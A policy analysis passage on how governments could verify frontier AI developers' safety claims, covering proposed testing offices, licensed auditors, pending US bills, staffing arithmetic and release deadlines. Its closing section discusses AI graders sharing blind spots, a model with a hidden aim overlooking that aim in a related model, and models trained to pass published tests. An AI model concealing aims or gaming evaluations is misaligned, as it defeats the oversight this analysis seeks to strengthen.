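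These counts don't measure how strict a country is. One binding law can matter more than dozens of guidance documents, yet a government that issues a lot of guidance adds more provisions to the total. The counts also include rules for organisations that only use AI, such as an office that drafts letters with a chatbot, and self-assessment may be adequate for them. The pattern is more worrying for developers of the most capable models, because the governments in this group would have to rely largely on tests done in other countries.

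## The capacity needed to verify AI developers' claims

No government yet has both the skilled testers and the legal powers to check AI developers' safety claims routinely. Most proposals to change this come from the United States, where most of the leading developers are. The proposals differ mainly over who would employ the checkers and who would pay them.

### Who could do the work

The most direct option is a larger government office. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding the American testing centre into a "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Its director could send warnings about AI directly to the President and the National Security Council.

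Government testers can use classified intelligence about weapons and hacking, and their income doesn't depend on developers. There are also very few developers to check. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, puts the number of leading American companies at about five and suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment market built from scratch.

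The main objection is that an administration could use power over releases for reasons other than safety, as Sexton warns in *Check Before Launch* (2026). When the Trump administration blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, it acted on another company's report of a way around the model's safeguards, not on a systematic evaluation. This risk is a good reason to protect the office's director and publish its findings, but a weaker reason to keep the office small, because the testing centre was already small and had no authority over releases when the administration blocked Fable 5.

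Federally funded research centres already have secure premises and suitable staff, so they could start sooner than a new office. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for them resembles the way agencies approve cloud services, in which outsiders assess the service and officials make the final decision. Outside assessment would take extra time and money, and officials have at most 30 days with a model under the current executive order. The centres also depend on their sponsors, as the end of the Institute for Defense Analyses' work for DOT&E showed.

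A third group of proposals relies on independent verification organisations, private auditors that the government would license. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require the biggest developers to hire one. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuseonx, this requirement applies to companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. The auditor would judge whether a company's published plan is good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including risk from models the company uses only internally. Somewhat smaller developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own plan, which a company with a weak plan could easily pass.

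Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make a detailed case for private auditors. They argue that governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do all the checking, and that auditors under strict confidentiality rules could examine records that companies can't reasonably publish. A supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies, could withdraw a poor auditor's accreditation. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess developers and could gain business from the plan. These authors also know from experience how much access assessors now get.

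Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally. They say the leading companies should soon move up to the second, where auditors would get more internal information and rely less on the company's statements. They accept that the top two levels aren't yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

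The main objection to licensed auditors is that the developers would pay them, as the plants in Gujarat paid theirs. amuseonx also warns that a shortage of licensed auditors could keep new developers out of the market. The bill tries to address both problems by having GAO review the auditors' independence and capacity every year. Sexton adds that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. The decision to suspend would therefore be subject to the political control that private auditors are supposed to avoid.

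Paying auditors from a common pool would remove the developer's power over its own auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and pay them from industry fees. The Gujarat trial is encouraging, since random assignment and central payment were two of the changes that made auditors more honest. The federation also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so private auditors under public supervision may be a better choice than agency staff. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, and an administration could put pressure on it through the choice of which auditors to accredit.

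A more serious weakness is that the fees would be optional. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out, and would lose little unless customers or governments held its absence against it. A compulsory fee would solve this. It would also help to distinguish the clearinghouse from the industry-funded standards body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed. Taylor (2026), who helped to set up the American testing centre in 2023, objects in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that Hassabis's plan "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured".

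A government could combine these options. For instance, its own staff could run the tests that need secret intelligence, while pooled auditors check company records. But every option would recruit from the same small group of specialists. Licensing private auditors might eventually attract more people to the field, but it wouldn't immediately increase the number who can do the work.

### Where the proposals stand

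None of these plans was law at the start of December 2026. The Great American AI Act exists only as a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. It would authorise $100 million a year for the testing centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Transformer reports that the draft would also move the centre out of its parent standards agency and have the centre license auditors.

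The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills so that each could go to the right committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the bills that cleared the House Science Committee had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the testing centre a legal basis and authorise $20 million a year for it. The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The $20 million figure is low because House rules stop a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Even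 if the bill passes, Congress will have to appropriate the money separately. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that the Future of AI Innovation Act, introduced in the Senate in February, would also give the centre a legal basis and make it easier for the government to hire AI specialists.

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five co-sponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only less strict state laws and would add audits of how far AI is building its own successors. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January,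 with Democratic majorities in both chambers, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Khan warns that if a federal law displaces state rules before the federal evaluator has working methods, neither system will protect the public in the meantime. California's law is already in force, but there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI-driven AI research.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for legislation but no bill. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and auditing, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could build its successors and set safety conditions for further advances. Common Dreams (2026) reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that the government could block models it judged unsafe, and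 that a powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop a stronger one.

The best argument for this plan is that it covers models before public release. A check at release comes too late if a company has already spent months using the model to build the next one.

Critics doubt that the plan would work or that Anthropic would fight for it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asked who would decide whether a risk report was good enough, and how a law could stop a determined company from gaming the report. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was an industry draft that would have restricted the government's power to block models. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so reviewing models one by one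 could lend approval to reckless development.

The objection is strongest against an office that certifies models as safe. An office that tests developers' claims can report that the evidence is inconclusive, which helps a government decide whether to allow a release.

The White House may prefer a lighter approach. Scott Kupor, vice chair of its new Super Intelligence Force, suggested in October that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance, according to MeriTalk. The task force has 120 days to make recommendations, according to TechRadar's *Yes, we will make that change*, so they are due around the start of February 2027.

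### How many analysts it would take

A simple calculation gives a sense of the scale. Suppose six developers each make four major releases a year, and each release comes with six kinds of claim: about dangerous abilities, safeguards, the model's conduct, security, the pace of AI research and the company's procedures. That makes 144 checks a year. If an analyst works 44 weeks a year, then

analysts needed = 144 × person-weeks per check / 44

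At eight person-weeks per check, the office would need about 26 full-time analysts. At 20 person-weeks, it would need about 65.

Published examples suggest that the higher figure is more realistic. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case spent about four person-months (17 person-weeks) on a single claim, working almost entirely from published documents. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If they work on it full time, that is about 26 person-weeks per claim, and 144 checks at that rate would need about 85 analysts. Apollo's work is a pilot, though, and later assessments may go faster.

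Some claims don't need a new check with every release. If the office examined each developer's security, procedures and research pace only twice a year, the number of checks would fall from 144 to 108. At 20 person-weeks each, those checks would take about 49 analysts.

Other factors that the estimate omits would raise it. Companies also use powerful models that they never release, and checking two of these per developer each year would add 72 checks and require about 33 more analysts. Some kinds of claim have no accepted test yet, so some staff would have to develop one. Analysts also can't always stand in for each other, since an office with many hacking experts would still need biologists to judge a claim about biological weapons.

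Developers also release models in bunches. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six checks at 20 person-weeks each come to 120 person-weeks per release, so checking all four models in five weeks would have taken about 96 people.

An office also needs managers, lawyers and administrators. The staffing ranges in the CAISI+ proposal imply that about three-quarters of its employees would do technical or security work. At that ratio, an office with 65 analysts would have nearly 90 employees.

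They would also need somewhere secure to work. CAISI+ would have its own cluster of 128 to 512 advanced AI chips, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. Protecting the cluster against hostile governments would be the hard part, and anyone who stole a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists says that without a secure enough cluster, the office couldn't safely hold the weights and its evaluations would be severely limited. The federation expects CAISI+ to take more than 18 months to reach full capacity, so Congress couldn't quickly make up for a late start by spending more.

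The proposed budget comes to roughly $840,000 to $1 million a year per technical employee, including overheads. Britain's AISI spends just under $900,000 per technical employee, so the estimate is plausible. At these rates, 65 analysts would cost between $54 million and $67 million a year, so the AI office would be smaller than CAPE but cost about as much.

The $20 million in the AI Security and Innovation Act would pay for about 22 technical staff at AISI's rate. The American centre has employed nearly twice as many people per dollar as AISI, so the money might pay for about 40. A staff of 40 would meet the low estimate of 26 analysts but fall well short of 65. The $100 million in the original draft would pay for about 112 at AISI's rate.

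### What money can't provide

Extra staff won't help much if developers can refuse to give them access, as they can under today's voluntary agreements. An effective law would give evaluators a right to see unreleased models and internal records, including test results that the developer left out of its public reports. The CAISI+ proposal calls only for a study of whether existing laws could provide access to models and whether Congress should add new powers.

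Evaluators also need to see a model early. Taylor thinks the American centre's main mistake in 2023 was not putting teams inside the companies, which it had neither the money nor the access to do. Chip factories measure a wafer at each stage of production, so engineers can find the faulty step in time to act. Most AI testing, by contrast, happens just before release, when a company has announced its plans and a serious fault is most expensive to fix.

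Pay is a further obstacle, because the people who can do this work could earn more at an AI company. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". This would bring in staff who have recent experience but expect to return to the industry. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, which would shrink the already small pool of candidates. A government could instead pay more and bar each analyst only from cases involving a recent or prospective employer.

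The office also needs a right to publish, and neither the company nor the administration should be able to take it away easily. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI can't request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Those are good terms, but a bad one bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

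Taylor wants the American centre to publish some of its tests and results alongside the classified ones. Taylor argues that people trust the algorithms that protect federal computers partly because those algorithms are public. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a good cipher stays secure when attackers know how it works, whereas a developer can train a model to pass a published test. The office could get most of the benefit by publishing its methods and scores and keeping the exact questions secret.

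### When the evaluator misses the deadline

A finding can affect a model's release only if it comes before the release decision. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require the testing centre to evaluate leading models before release. But the centre couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the centre missed its deadline. Khan points out that the centre's capacity to keep up would limit how strong such a rule could be.

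The rule could weaken quickly if the office has too few analysts. Suppose developers make 24 major releases a year at random times, or about two in an average 30-day period. Each needs 120 person-weeks of checking, which would keep 28 analysts busy for the whole period. Any release the office lacks the staff to check in that period goes ahead unchecked.

| Analysts at work | Releases the office can check in 30 days | Average share released unchecked |
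|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1 | 56% |
| 56 | 2 | 27% |
| 84 | 3 | 11% |
| 112 | 4 | 4% |

With 56 analysts, the office would have enough people for the average workload but would still miss more than a quarter of releases, because it would be overloaded in some months and have idle staff in others. Real releases may be even more bunched, since companies often respond to each other's launches. The office could check the riskiest models first, which would make the missed releases less worrying.

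A deadline of this kind also gives developers a reason to delay. A developer with something to hide could submit its model during a busy month or take three weeks to answer a question. The law could discourage slow answers by counting time only after the evaluator has everything it has asked for.

The alternative is to make the developer wait until the evaluator finishes. Understaffing would then delay products instead of letting them through unchecked, and the companies would have a strong reason to lobby for a bigger office. American drug companies already pay fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide by a target date, though a drug remains unapproved if the FDA misses that date.

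Waiting has drawbacks, however. Sexton observes that developers release new models every few months, while agencies such as the FDA can take years to act. A slow office could hold up a model that would help hospitals or let companies find flaws in their software before criminals do. An administration could also use the office to punish a company without giving a reason.

A compromise would extend the deadline automatically for a limited time, then require a named official to sign a public statement before an unchecked model could go on sale, much as the Nunn-McCurdy rules do for weapons programs that run over budget. Meanwhile, the developer could offer the model to a small group of trusted customers. Amodei's waiting period would work similarly for AI research. According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend the 60 to 90 days, so the developer couldn't wait for the period to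 end.

### How far AI tools could cut the work

Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audits wherever feasible and monitoring developers' systems continuously between full reviews. AI tools can write thousands of test prompts, run them and sort the answers. They could also read far more internal records than a team of people can.

If AI tools could do half the work in a check that takes 20 person-weeks, and cut the time for that half by 90 per cent, the check would take 11 person-weeks. The office would then need 36 analysts for its 144 checks instead of 65. Even faster tools would hardly help, because interviewing staff, inspecting premises and judging the developer's argument would still take ten person-weeks.

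AI is also speeding up the developers. If each made eight major releases a year instead of four, the office would need 72 analysts even with these tools, more than it needed without them at four releases a year.

The most capable tool for checking a model might be another model from the same developer. It could easily share the first model's weaknesses, because a developer tends to train its models in similar ways. Suppose two AI graders each miss 20 per cent of harmful answers. Together they would miss only 4 per cent if their errors were unrelated, but still 20 per cent if they had the same blind spots. A model with a hidden aim might also overlook signs of that aim in a closely related model. And if the tool ran on the developer's computers, the company might be able to see what the evaluators were looking for.

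Using a rival's model would reduce some of these risks, but the rival would benefit from a bad result, and evaluators might have to send one company's secrets to another. A downloadable model running on the office's own computers would keep the secrets safe, though it might be less capable than the model it was checking.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise records that are too sensitive for auditors to read. That could give auditors some information from evidence that companies now withhold entirely. But the auditors would depend on the summary and could not easily tell if it left out an important record.

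The office can limit these problems by using several unrelated models and planting known faults to see how many each model catches. People should also recheck a random sample of the results, as in the Gujarat trial.

Some results are easy to trust whichever model produced them. Taylor notes that anyone can download a computer-checkable mathematical proof and verify it within minutes. Similarly, if an AI tool finds a prompt that defeats a product's safeguards, an analyst can try the prompt, but a report that the tool found no such prompt is much harder to check.
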